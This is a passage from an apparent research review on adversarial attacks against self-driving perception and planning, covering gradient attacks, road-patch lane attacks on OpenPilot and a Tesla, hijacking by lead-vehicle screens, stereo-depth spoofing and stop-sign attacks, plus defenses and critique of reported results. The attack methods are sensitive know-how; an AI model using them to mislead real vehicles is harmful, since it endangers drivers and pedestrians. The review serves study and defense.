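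Wu, Yunas and colleagues measured the difference on an NVIDIA-designed network that steers directly from camera images. The network took images of 160 by 320 pixels and output a steering value from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The table shows the average change in that value in the Udacity simulator. The perturbation budgets appear to be in brightness steps.

| Budget ε | Random signs | Chosen for each frame | Ratio of the two | One chosen pattern for all frames |
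|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.1448 | about 700 | 0.0373 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.4779 | 239 | 0.1109 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.7329 | 153 | 0.1294 |
| 4 | 0.0150 | 1.4895 | 99 | 0.1131 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 2.4469 | 88 | 0.1275 |

The weakest perturbation chosen for each frame had five times the effect of the strongest noise. With a budget of 1, the simulated car drove off the road within several seconds. With a budget of 8, the average change exceeded the whole range from −1 to 1.

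Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues had already attacked a steering network in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019). They increased its squared error by a factor of up to 69, which corresponds to a roughly eightfold increase in the steering-angle error.

Higher resolution gives the attacker more values to change. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the effect of a chosen perturbation would grow in proportion to d, the number of input values. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this to √d in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Engineers normally give a network smaller starting weights when it has more inputs, so the slope of the output with respect to each input shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. As resolution rises, the effect of random noise therefore stays about the same, while the effect of a chosen perturbation grows. Simon-Gabriel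 and colleagues proved this for untrained networks and found that the growth persisted after training, although strong penalties on steep slopes weakened it.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by shrinking the same photographs to several resolutions. Across a range of network designs, attacks needed less distortion at higher resolutions. It is still not known whether the cause lies in the images or in the networks. Both studies used classifiers, but the gradient argument applies whether the output is a category score or a distance, so I expect lane estimates to behave similarly.

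### Where the linear picture fails

In the table, 80 times the budget produces only 17 times the error, whereas a linear steering network would produce 80 times the error. The ratio of the error from chosen perturbations to the error from random ones falls from about 700 at the smallest budget to 88 at the largest. In a linear network, this ratio would be the same at every budget and no higher than about 490 for an image of that size. The ratio at the smallest budget exceeds that limit even after allowing for rounding, so something other than a linear response seems to matter even there.

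Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning their slopes are constant within a small region of possible images and change abruptly at its border. If the linear explanation were exactly right, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. For small image classifiers, Sotoudeh and Thakur calculated every border on the straight line between the two and found many. On one set of images, the adversarial direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many borders as a random direction. Along the line to the adversarial image, the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average.

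They conclude that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. Yet Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order formula closely predicted the damage in their own experiments. The two results can be reconciled because the attack doesn't need constant slopes. It only needs the slopes to agree on balance with the signs of the perturbation, which they can do even if individual slopes change a great deal. The linear argument explains well why chosen perturbations cause larger errors than random ones, but it predicts poorly how large an error a perturbation of a given size will cause. It remains the standard account, and *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still attributes the attacks to near-linearity.

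In lane detectors, software may drop a line once the network's confidence in it falls below a cut-off, or switch to a neighbouring line. The estimated offset then jumps, which the gradient at the original image does not predict.

### One step or many

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the first-order result into an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It calculates the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget:

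δ = ε sign(∇J(x)).

Here J is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, which for classifiers is usually the training loss. Wu, Yunas and colleagues set J to the steering output to push the car right, and to its negative to push the car left.

Because the slopes change along the way, a single large step may overshoot or head in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

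x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α sign(∇J(x_t))).

The step size is α, and Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were all similar. They conjecture that no other method using only gradients would do much better.

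This is good evidence that PGD is a strong test, but it can't rule out a rare perturbation that causes a far larger error. Only a certified bound can do that, and *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) notes that researchers have explored such bounds less for models with numerical outputs than for classifiers.

PGD can cause much larger errors than FGSM. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests both on networks that predict a car's path from 97 numbers, including its speed, its offset in the lane and the positions of nearby vehicles. The networks ran on a real Audi Q8 but did not control it. Without an attack, errors were below 0.08 m. With a budget of 0.05, FGSM increased the error at the end of the path by 1.8 to 2.9 m. PGD often increased it by more than 5 m, and by nearly 8 m in the worst case.

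With only 97 inputs, √d is about 10, so high dimension explains little of the error. The slopes must have been steep. The perturbation budget was also larger than it sounds, because Mohan and colleagues applied the same 0.05 to every quantity regardless of its units, which allowed a change of 5 cm in a position but almost 3° in a heading measured in radians.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested both methods on a small robot that follows a track by camera. On the robot's steering scale, the average deviation was 0.018 without an attack, 0.196 with random noise, 0.272 with FGSM and 0.419 with PGD. Noise caused nearly as much deviation as FGSM, which seems to contradict the cancellation argument, but the paper does not give the strength of the noise, and FGSM could change each pixel by roughly 57 brightness steps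 out of 255, far too much for a linear approximation to hold. PGD also cut the robot's frame rate by 68.5%, but the lag probably explains only a small part of PGD's effect, since slowing unaltered frames by a similar amount produced deviations below 0.1.

### The Waterloo lane-keeping agent

The steering networks above turn an image directly into a command. *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping* (Dinashi, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, studies a chain of two networks in the CARLA simulator. The first detects the lane and outputs a mask, an image that marks the lane pixels. The second predicts a steering angle from the mask and the camera image. OpenPilot uses an ordinary controller for that second step, so Dinashi's agent has an additional learned part to attack.

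Dinashi assumed an attacker who knows both networks' weights and can alter pixels digitally within a limit. She applied FGSM and PGD at different points in the chain to separate weaknesses in lane detection from weaknesses in steering. In one configuration, the image altered to mislead the lane detector also reached the steering predictor. She measured how often and how quickly the attacks made the agent fail in closed loop, and separately measured steering error on recorded images.

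The steering predictor was clearly the weakest part. Perturbations aimed at it consistently caused rapid failures, while those aimed at the lane detector had to be much larger to have a comparable effect. On recorded images, perturbations aligned with the gradient increased the steering error by orders of magnitude, while random noise of equal size had a negligible effect. This difference is expected from the √d argument and matches the measurements by Wu, Yunas and colleagues. The public abstract of the thesis gives its results without figures, and the university has embargoed the full text for two years from April 2026.

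At least two things may explain why the lane detector was harder to exploit. First, an attack on it increases the error in its mask, and many mask errors have little effect on steering, whereas an attack on the steering predictor directly increases the quantity that moves the car. Second, when the mask is wrong, the steering predictor can still use the camera image, unless it also receives the altered image.

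The result is not a general ranking of lane detection and steering. In a car with a conventional controller, the lane detector may be the only learned part between the camera and the wheels. A conventional controller can also block an attack. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that patches shifted a network's predicted aim angle, but that fixed rules or proportional-integral-derivative control overrode the prediction.

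### Training against perturbations

Dinashi then retrained the steering predictor on adversarial images. This substantially reduced its sensitivity to gradient-based attacks and consistently improved safety in closed loop. The method, adversarial training, replaces the ordinary training objective with

min over θ of the average of [max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct output and L for the loss. The inner step finds a damaging perturbation for each training image, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the error it causes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, for small budgets, training on FGSM images amounts to adding a penalty proportional to ε Σ |∂L/∂x_i|. Adversarial training therefore flattens the slopes that the attack exploits.

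Adding random noise to the training images is a much weaker defence than adversarial training, for the same reason that random noise is a weak attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. A larger version trained adversarially misclassified 17.9%. Control networks trained with random noise misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

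*Securing the Lane* (2025) found noise more useful against patch attacks on lane detectors. Both Gaussian noise and adversarial training significantly reduced the attacks' success without lowering accuracy, while blurring the image did not help much. Patches cover only part of the image, so this result doesn't directly conflict with the earlier one, but the two suggest that a defence has to be tested against the particular attack it is meant to stop.

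Even after adversarial training, the network built by Mądry and colleagues misclassified 54% of images from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, under their strongest attack. They also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training a network past the point of lowest loss could still raise its accuracy, but made its slopes much steeper. Training for the last few points on a benchmark may therefore make a network easier to attack.

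### When the perturbation has to be an object

Changing pixels digitally requires access to the car's software, and an intruder with that access may have simpler options, such as overwriting the network's output instead of its input. When Nguyen and colleagues did this, the average steering deviation was 0.723, compared with 0.419 from PGD, and the attack took negligible computation. Placing an object on the road requires no software access but controls the pixels much less precisely.

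An attacker who alters a physical object changes only the pixels it occupies, so the sum Σ |g_i| includes only those pixels. If the slopes are spread evenly across the image and the object fills 5% of it, the attacker must change each pixel 20 times as much for the same first-order effect. A change of one brightness step becomes 20 steps, which people may notice. Physical perturbations therefore tend to be stronger and more local than digital ones, which can be faint and cover the whole image.

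A camera loses fine detail when it views the road at a shallow angle. For a camera 1.2 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel at a distance of 10 m covers about 1 cm across the road and 8 cm along it. At 20 m, it covers about 2 cm by 33 cm. Detail smaller than the area a pixel covers blurs into its surroundings, so a pattern that depends on individual pixels at close range disappears farther away.

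A printer can't reproduce every shade of a perturbation, the same ink looks different in sun, in shade and under streetlights, and the camera adjusts its exposure. To work on the road, the perturbation therefore has to keep its effect across a range of brightness and contrast, not only at exact colour values.

The object also stays the same while the camera moves past it. Let g_(k,i) be the slope for point i of the pattern in frame k. Under the linear approximation, the largest average effect of one fixed pattern over n frames is

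ε Σ_i |(1/n) Σ_k g_(k,i)|.

The average effect of a single pattern used on every frame can never exceed that of patterns chosen separately for each frame, because slopes that change sign from one frame to the next cancel when averaged. If the slopes in different frames were unrelated, the effect over 20 frames would fall by a factor of about 4.5. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the actual reduction should be smaller.

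In Wu, Yunas and colleagues' table, a single digital pattern for all frames, with a budget of 1, had 23% of the effect of patterns chosen frame by frame, and larger budgets hardly helped. This may be partly because their method stopped adjusting the pattern for an image once the steering pointed the desired way. *UniAda* (2026) describes a stronger method of finding one pattern for all frames, which shifted the steering of a different network by an average of 29.2° in simulated videos, compared with about 1° for FGSM.

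These constraints favour patterns with coarse, stable features that the network already relies on, which for a lane detector are lines. *Tricking Lane Detection*, a study of a real vehicle, first searched for perturbations in the camera image and then translated them into small markings on the road, which the car's software could detect as a lane. Nguyen and colleagues projected false lane lines in front of their robot without using a gradient, and the average steering deviation was 0.274, almost the same as with FGSM.

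## What attacks have done to whole driving systems

An attack that changes a network's output threatens safety only if the car then leaves its lane, hits something or breaks a traffic rule. Researchers have looked for these effects mostly in simulators, but also in production cars and small indoor robots. Lane attacks came first, and they still include the clearest case of a successful attack on a production car.

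### Stickers at a crossroads

By putting small white stickers on the road, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab made a Tesla follow a lane that did not exist. The academic paper that followed, *Too Good to Be Safe* by Jing, Tang and colleagues, describes tests on a Model S with 2018 software. The researchers started with no knowledge of its lane detector, but they had the car, and after reverse-engineering its software they could feed altered images to the detector and see which lanes it reported.

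The detector found real lines well, but it was too sensitive and also detected marks so faint that a driver would hardly notice them. In the main road test, the car steered itself through a crossroads at a little over 40 km/h, with nobody touching the wheel. The painted lines stopped at the junction, the detector identified the stickers as a lane line, and the car swerved into the oncoming lane, ending up 5.1 m to the side.

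Jing and colleagues argue that a driver could not have reacted in time, because the car needed only 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 m sideways. This figure is hard to accept, because it is exactly how long a car at 40 km/h takes to move that far sideways if it is already travelling at 30° to the road. A car that starts out straight would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s² to do the same, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. At 3 m/s², the move takes at least 1.8 seconds. That is longer than the reaction times they cite, 1.20 to 1.35 seconds, so an alert driver might have reacted in time.

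Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour, stressed that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan to fix the weakness. The paper gives no success rate over repeated drives. Sato and colleagues also object that the attack works where lane lines are missing, outside the conditions lane keeping is designed for. That is true, but the car kept steering itself through the junction, so its driver could encounter the hazard in ordinary use.

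### The dirty road patch

Sato and colleagues attacked lane keeping on roads with clear lane lines, where it should work best. They assume an attacker who has the same lane-keeping system as the victim, knows exactly how it works and has a model of how the victim's car moves. The attacker can record the target road in advance and lay a patch there without arousing suspicion. They also assume the victim drives at the speed limit with no vehicle close ahead. Full knowledge of the system is realistic for OpenPilot, whose code is public, but harder to get for closed systems.

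The main experiment digitally added patches to recordings of 80 real driving scenarios and simulated how OpenPilot would steer. With the faintest of three patterns, the car exceeded the lane-departure limits in all but two scenarios (97.5%), taking 0.903 seconds on average when it did. With the two stronger patterns, it exceeded them in every scenario, and slightly sooner. These times are well below the 2.5 seconds allowed for a driver to react.

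Drivers may not react to the patch before it affects the car. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than 25% said they would take over before then, even with the most visible pattern.

For comparison, the researchers tested a stronger form of the Keen Lab attack by drawing solid white lines on the same stretches of road. With 12 m of altered road, the drawn lines succeeded in 2.5% of scenarios and the dirty patch in 66%. With 36 m, the lines succeeded in 54% and the patch in 100%. Real lane lines evidently protect a car quite well against a short false line, but much less against a pattern optimised to bend the detected lane.

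To check that the patch still works when printed, the team built a road at 1:12 scale and pointed OpenPilot's camera at it. With the patch, the system commanded 24.5° of steering to the left, close to the planned 23.4°, compared with 0.9° to the right without it. The effect persisted under 12 lighting levels, but the brightest was 1,210 lux, and a sunny afternoon is more than 20 times brighter.

The team simulated one scenario with a highway barrier and one with an oncoming truck, running each ten times from each of 18 starting positions. Every run ended in a collision. The simulated patch was 70 m long, almost twice the length with which the attack had succeeded in all 80 recorded scenarios.

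In the real-vehicle trials, a Toyota Camry with OpenPilot drove at about 28 mph on a dead-end road. It hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten attack trials and in none of the ten normal ones. The researchers created the attack by injecting a trace recorded in the simulator at the output of the lane detector, without laying a patch on the road. The trials therefore tested the controller, the car and its other safety features, but not whether a patch on asphalt would mislead the camera.

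Lane departure warning gave no alert because it used the same corrupted lane estimate. Forward collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues attributed this to cautious settings, but the system may also not have responded to the boxes because they didn't look like a vehicle or a person.

### Steering a car to a chosen destination

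More recent attacks can do harm without taking the car out of its lane. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents JackZebra, an attack in which a vehicle with a screen on its back drives ahead of the victim and leads it along the attacker's route. The screen switches between images that make the victim's network steer by different amounts. The lead vehicle watches the victim through a rear camera and changes the image when the victim strays from the route. This gives the attacker a feedback loop too, so it can correct for an image that makes the victim steer too weakly or too strongly.

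In the CARLA simulator, Sun and colleagues attacked two driving models, SimLingo, which includes a language model, and the smaller TCP. Both plan a path from camera images. For each of 13 ordinary routes, the researchers built three false routes, which passed through one, two or three junctions. They counted a hijack as successful if the car came within a few metres of the attacker's destination in time.

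| Junctions on the false route | SimLingo hijacked | TCP hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Total | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

The decline in success on longer routes makes sense, since the attacker has to succeed at every junction, but with 13 routes in each group it could also be chance. Some attacks failed because the simulation software crashed, and others because traffic lights or narrow roads kept the two vehicles from staying in formation. The team repeated one route in 14 kinds of weather and light, and the attack did not succeed in three of them: heavy rain at noon, heavy rain at sunset, and a cloudy sunset whose reflections changed the screen's colours.

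The victim's steering changed in the intended direction after only about three-quarters of the image switches. Feedback probably explains how the car could still reach its destination. Another possibility is that the models tend to follow whatever vehicle is in front. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the victim would have followed the same vehicle with a blank screen, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the images.

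In one test, a small indoor robot car ran TCP over a wireless link and was set to drive straight behind another robot, which carried a phone displaying adversarial patches. In one room, the car's average steering angle was 20.5° to the left with the "left" patch, 13.1° to the right with the "right" patch, and 1.4° without a patch. The patches clearly affected the steering, but the test didn't include junctions or road speeds.

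The hijacked car stays in its lane, so a limit on lateral deviation would not catch this attack. In a comparison of traffic violations, the car ran no red lights and made two stop-sign errors, both because it did not stop again after the lead vehicle moved off.

### Collisions from a patch on another vehicle

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that choose from a fixed list of candidate paths. A network scores each path using the camera images, and the car takes the highest-scoring one. When a safe path and an unsafe one have similar scores, a slight change in the image can reverse their order, and the planned path jumps from one to the other. The tested planners make no separate safety check after that choice.

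Their attack, DERAIL, targets this choice. They tested it on four planners using NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives. In the version they call physical, software pastes one fixed pattern onto other vehicles in the images. They did not print a patch or drive the chosen paths in a real car. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the car was at fault in a collision or left the drivable area.

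| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random pattern | Collisions, DERAIL patch | Off-road, no patch | Off-road, DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The collision rate rose about tenfold for DiffusionDrive but hardly at all for GTRS-DP. Random patterns had little effect, so the increases come from the optimised design, not just from covering part of a vehicle.

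In tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, patches increased collisions more than off-road driving for all four planners, though off-road driving also rose slightly for three of them across all the recordings. They conclude that patches cause frontal collisions without wider failures, but they base this on a test on a single recording, in which off-road driving stayed at zero. That test's percentages are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests it had only 12 scenes. If so, the reported doubling of DiffusionDrive's collisions from 16.7% to 33.3% was a rise from two to four.

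The location of the patch may explain this. A pattern on the vehicle ahead can disturb the decision to brake while the road edges stay visible. When the researchers digitally altered the whole front-camera image by at most 8 brightness steps, DiffusionDrive went off the road in 32% of scenarios and collided in 38%. The planners can therefore make large sideways errors, but a patch on another vehicle seldom causes them.

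### Blurred frames and garbled instructions

An attacker may also interfere with the camera itself. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated three such attacks in CARLA. The first imitates sound waves that disturb the motion sensors of an image stabiliser, which then compensates for movement that isn't happening and blurs the picture. The second adds ghost objects to the images digitally, and the third imitates electromagnetic interference that leaves coloured stripes. They attacked two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, whose lidar and other sensors kept working normally.

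Blur did the most damage. The driving score in the table is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation.

| Blurred frames | Transfuser: score | Transfuser: mean distance from lane centre | Interfuser: score | Interfuser: mean distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.23 m | 74 | 0.14 m |
| Every frame | 0.1 | 1.47 m | 1.5 | 5.13 m |
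| Every 4th | 18 | 0.13 m | 26 | 0.10 m |
| Every 11th | 36 | 0.22 m | 70 | 0.19 m |

Both cars left their lanes when every frame was blurred. When only every fourth frame was blurred, they stayed slightly closer to the centre of the lane than in normal driving, but their scores still fell by well over half. The penalties must therefore have come mainly from collisions or traffic violations rather than lane departures. This fits the earlier steering analysis, in which isolated bad frames hardly move a car sideways.

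The other two attacks produced erratic results. Stripes of high severity in every frame stopped Transfuser after about 3 m, but the same stripes in every fourth frame left it with a perfect score. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack because its caution made it run out of time, yet it scored 100 in three of the nine stripe tests. All the tests used one route of 1,130 m, and the scores look like the results of single drives. Transfuser's 36, for instance, is exactly the score left after the penalty for two collisions with vehicles. Small differences between settings therefore mean little, but the effect of continuous blur is too large to doubt.

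Some newer models also take written instructions, which an attacker can target instead of the camera. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which write out their reasoning and then output a path. The attacks corrupted only the text, with changed capitals, scrambled words and stray characters like those a poor speech-to-text system might produce.

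In closed-loop simulation of 50 recorded scenes, random corruption at every step pushed the first model off its path in 72% of scenes and the newer version in 48%. A scene counts, whether or not the car crashes, if over some stretch of the drive the car strays further from the reference path than it did with clean text, by more than a set margin. Two drives with clean text would also differ somewhat, so part of the 72% may be ordinary variation.

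The written reasoning was a poor guide to the driving. Corrupted text often changed the reasoning without much effect on the path, and sometimes the path changed while the reasoning stayed nearly the same. An engineer therefore can't assume that the car is following a sensible explanation.

### False distances from stereo cameras

A stereo camera measures distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses and d the shift of the point from one image to the other, the distance is

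Z = fB/d.

The calculation depends on matching the right points. *DoubleStar* (2021) exploited matching software that looks for similar shapes and colours without understanding the scene. Two separate bright lights could pass for one object, producing a phantom obstacle close to the camera. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found that simple repeating patterns, made without machine learning, can change the measured distance of a real obstacle. A repeating pattern gives the software several similar-looking matches, each implying a different distance.

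On the ZED2, a commercial camera, an attacker could make obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. The difference may be partly because, under the formula, moving an obstacle's apparent position farther away takes a smaller pixel error than moving it the same distance closer. With f = 700 pixels and B = 0.12 m (illustrative values), an obstacle at 20 m produces a shift of 4.2 pixels. Making it appear at 40 m takes an error of 2.1 pixels, while making it appear at 8 m takes an error of 6.3 pixels.

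Making an obstacle look closer can cause needless braking. In a real driving setting, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. Making an obstacle look farther away is potentially worse. A car at 40 km/h that brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 21 m to stop. If its perception overestimates the distance by 20 m throughout, it starts braking less than a metre before the obstacle. Bhupathiraju and colleagues demonstrated the attack at speeds up to 40 km/h, but only in the CARLA simulator.

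### High miss rates, no missed stops

The strongest doubts about such attacks come from researchers who build them. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), written in part by three members of the dirty road patch team, examines altered stop signs. Earlier studies had mostly judged these attacks by how often a detector missed the sign in individual frames.

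Researchers printed altered signs at full size, filmed them from 4 to 45 m away, and recorded how often four object detectors found them. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 25 to 35 mph, with software removing the sign from the car's perception output as often as the real detectors had missed it. The most effective attack had a 71% success rate against the detectors alone, but none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line in any setting where it stopped correctly for a normal sign.

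The attack caused only a small part of the 71% miss rate. That figure is an average over nine distance ranges, and in five of them this detector, YOLOv2, never found even the unaltered sign. Averaging the published rates for the unaltered sign gives 66%, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. For the newer YOLOv5, the attack raised the miss rate from 26% to 41%. Part of the gap between component-level and system-level results therefore comes from counting a missed sign as a successful attack even when it was too far away for the detector to find unaltered.

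Distance, tracking and planning account for the rest. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 m to stop, so it could still stop in time if an attack hid the sign at 40 m but the detector found it at 20 m. Most of the attacks worked best at long range and weakened as the sign grew larger in the image. Between 15 and 20 m, where detection mattered most, one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. The tracker kept track of the sign through short gaps in detection, and the planner could brake harder to make up for a late detection.

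In a test at 35 mph where the car braked at 3.4 m/s², one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. When the car braked at 6 m/s², the attack caused no violations with either setting.

The simulation may also understate the danger. It removed detections at random in each frame, whereas real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, which makes them harder for a tracker to compensate for. Each setting also had only ten runs, and zero violations in ten runs is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 26%.

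Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking, which raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. Against YOLOv5, the rate was 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. The original attacks therefore failed more because they were aimed at the wrong distances than because the car was inherently safe.

The original attacks sometimes succeeded against other targets. Depending on the detector, a printed T-shirt meant to hide a pedestrian led to simulated collisions in 60% to 100% of runs at 35 mph and 0% to 20% at 25 mph. A slower car needs less distance to stop, so it can detect the pedestrian later and still stop in time.

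### Altered signs and four production cars

Attackers often have to design an attack on one network and use it on another, because manufacturers keep their networks secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled the perception system of a commercial car in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) examined how general such results are by testing three published methods of hiding signs from recognition systems on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024.

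The attacks never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, car and type of sign. In the other two, they hid a stop sign from the same car in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original studies for attacks transferred to other networks.

Part of the explanation may be a form of memory that the researchers found in these cars. They showed a stationary car a sign for as little as one second, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars kept registering the sign until they had passed its position. This memory depends on location, whereas an ordinary tracker drops an object after a few seconds.

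Such memory makes signs hard to hide but easy to fake. Suppose the car has n separate chances to detect a sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability p. Hiding a real sign requires success every time, with probability

pⁿ,

while a fake sign needs to succeed only once, with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each of ten chances hides it at all ten only 35% of the time. A fake sign that works 10% of the time at each chance works at least once 65% of the time. These figures assume that the chances are independent. If failures cluster, hiding becomes easier and faking harder. When Wang, Xie and colleagues took the memory into account, some hiding attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less.

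Memory can't fully explain the low success rate, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop signs had it. Differences between the cars' networks and the networks used to design the attacks may contribute as much.

The tests also favoured the cars, because they took place on a rooftop car park at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m to a sign, compared with 3.2 seconds at 35 mph, so it has far more chances to detect the sign. Each combination was tried only three times, and three failures are consistent with a true attack success rate as high as 63%. The researchers also judged success by the sign on the dashboard display, not by whether the car braked. The results are good evidence that published attacks don't transfer reliably to production cars, but weaker evidence that such cars are safe from an attack designed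 for them.

### Why lane errors may get through

The protections that work when an attack hides a stop sign help much less when an attack shifts the perceived lane. A sign stays in one place, so the system can locate it from a single clear view and use that location until the car has passed. The car's position within its lane keeps changing, so the system has to keep estimating it. One correct frame among 20 bad ones corrects the steering only briefly before the next error.

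Road patches also avoid a difficulty of sign attacks, which have to succeed while the sign is still far away and small in the image. A road patch is large and lies directly in front of the car, where the lane estimate matters most for steering. Lane keeping also has no equivalent of late, hard braking, because a car steering towards a false lane centre does not correct its course until the estimate recovers.

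The objection about component-level scores also applies less to the evidence for lane attacks, because Sato and colleagues judged success by how far the car moved and included the controller and steering limit from the start.

Even so, no experiment described here put a dirty road patch in front of a moving production car. The 80 scenarios used digital patches, the collisions with the barrier and the truck happened in a simulator, and the Camry received injected errors. Keen Lab did mislead a production car with markings on a real road, but the car was running 2018 software and the junction had no lane lines. The attackers also had access to OpenPilot's code. When Sato and colleagues tried patches designed for one version of its lane detector on other versions, the success rate averaged 63%. That is far higher than the success rate of the sign attacks on production cars, but all the versions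 came from the same developer, so the rate for an unfamiliar manufacturer's system could be much lower.

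## Whether deliberate and natural errors are the same kind of failure

A dirty road patch placed by an attacker and an ordinary tar seam can shift the perceived lane by the same amount. Whether engineers should treat the two errors as one kind of failure depends on why they are classifying them. The errors have the same effect on the car and their causes partly overlap, but their likelihoods have very little in common.

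### The same error has the same effect

In the simple steering model, the effect of an error does not depend on its source. Zhang and colleagues also judged the natural illusions in LanEvil++ by the same 0.285 m limit that Sato and colleagues had used for adversarial road patches.

Abrecht and colleagues treat deliberate and natural errors alike in safety analysis as well. They follow the chain of causes in ISO 21448, which starts with a triggering condition. Their examples of triggering conditions include an adversarial patch that makes a network miss a stop sign and a genuine road sign of a type the network has never seen.

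Deliberate and natural errors are equivalent only when the sequence of errors is the same, and an attacker can create sequences that ordinary roads rarely produce. The JackZebra attack, for instance, changed its images in response to the victim car's movements, whereas a tar seam in the road stays the same however the car moves.

### Errors in random noise and errors under attack

The best-known arguments for a common cause date from 2019. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether adversarial perturbations should surprise anyone, given how often networks fail on noisy images. Suppose a classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image wrong, where the noise in each colour value has standard deviation σ. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the nearest error lies at a distance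 of

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

from the clean image. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a small photograph with 3,072 colour values is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. For an image with 150,528 values, the ratio would be about 167.

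The formula also shows how little protection an engineer gains by making random failures rarer:

| Error rate in noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Random failures become ten million times rarer from the top row to the bottom, but the attacker needs a perturbation only 2.6 times as large.

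Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the distances to the nearest errors that PGD could find in several image classifiers. For most test images, the two were close. In one example the formula predicted 0.246 and PGD found an error at 0.189, although a different attack on the same image found another wrong answer at 0.024. They also applied a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a network misclassifies a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies, and μ is below one half, at least half of those copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, but the clean image may not.

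This is strong evidence that errors in Gaussian noise and adversarial errors are the same kind of failure, at least in classifiers. The evidence is much weaker for shadows and tar seams, which are structured shapes, not random noise, and Ford and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is more complicated for other kinds of corruption. They also found an exception, in which adversarial training made a network that reads handwritten digits robust to small perturbations but didn't improve its performance in noise.

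One side result suggests that ordinary processing, with no intent to mislead a classifier, can do as much damage as an attacker. A classifier trained with noise recognised 57% of very noisy images, but only 10% after JPEG compression had changed them in ways people can hardly see.

### Features that predict well but break easily

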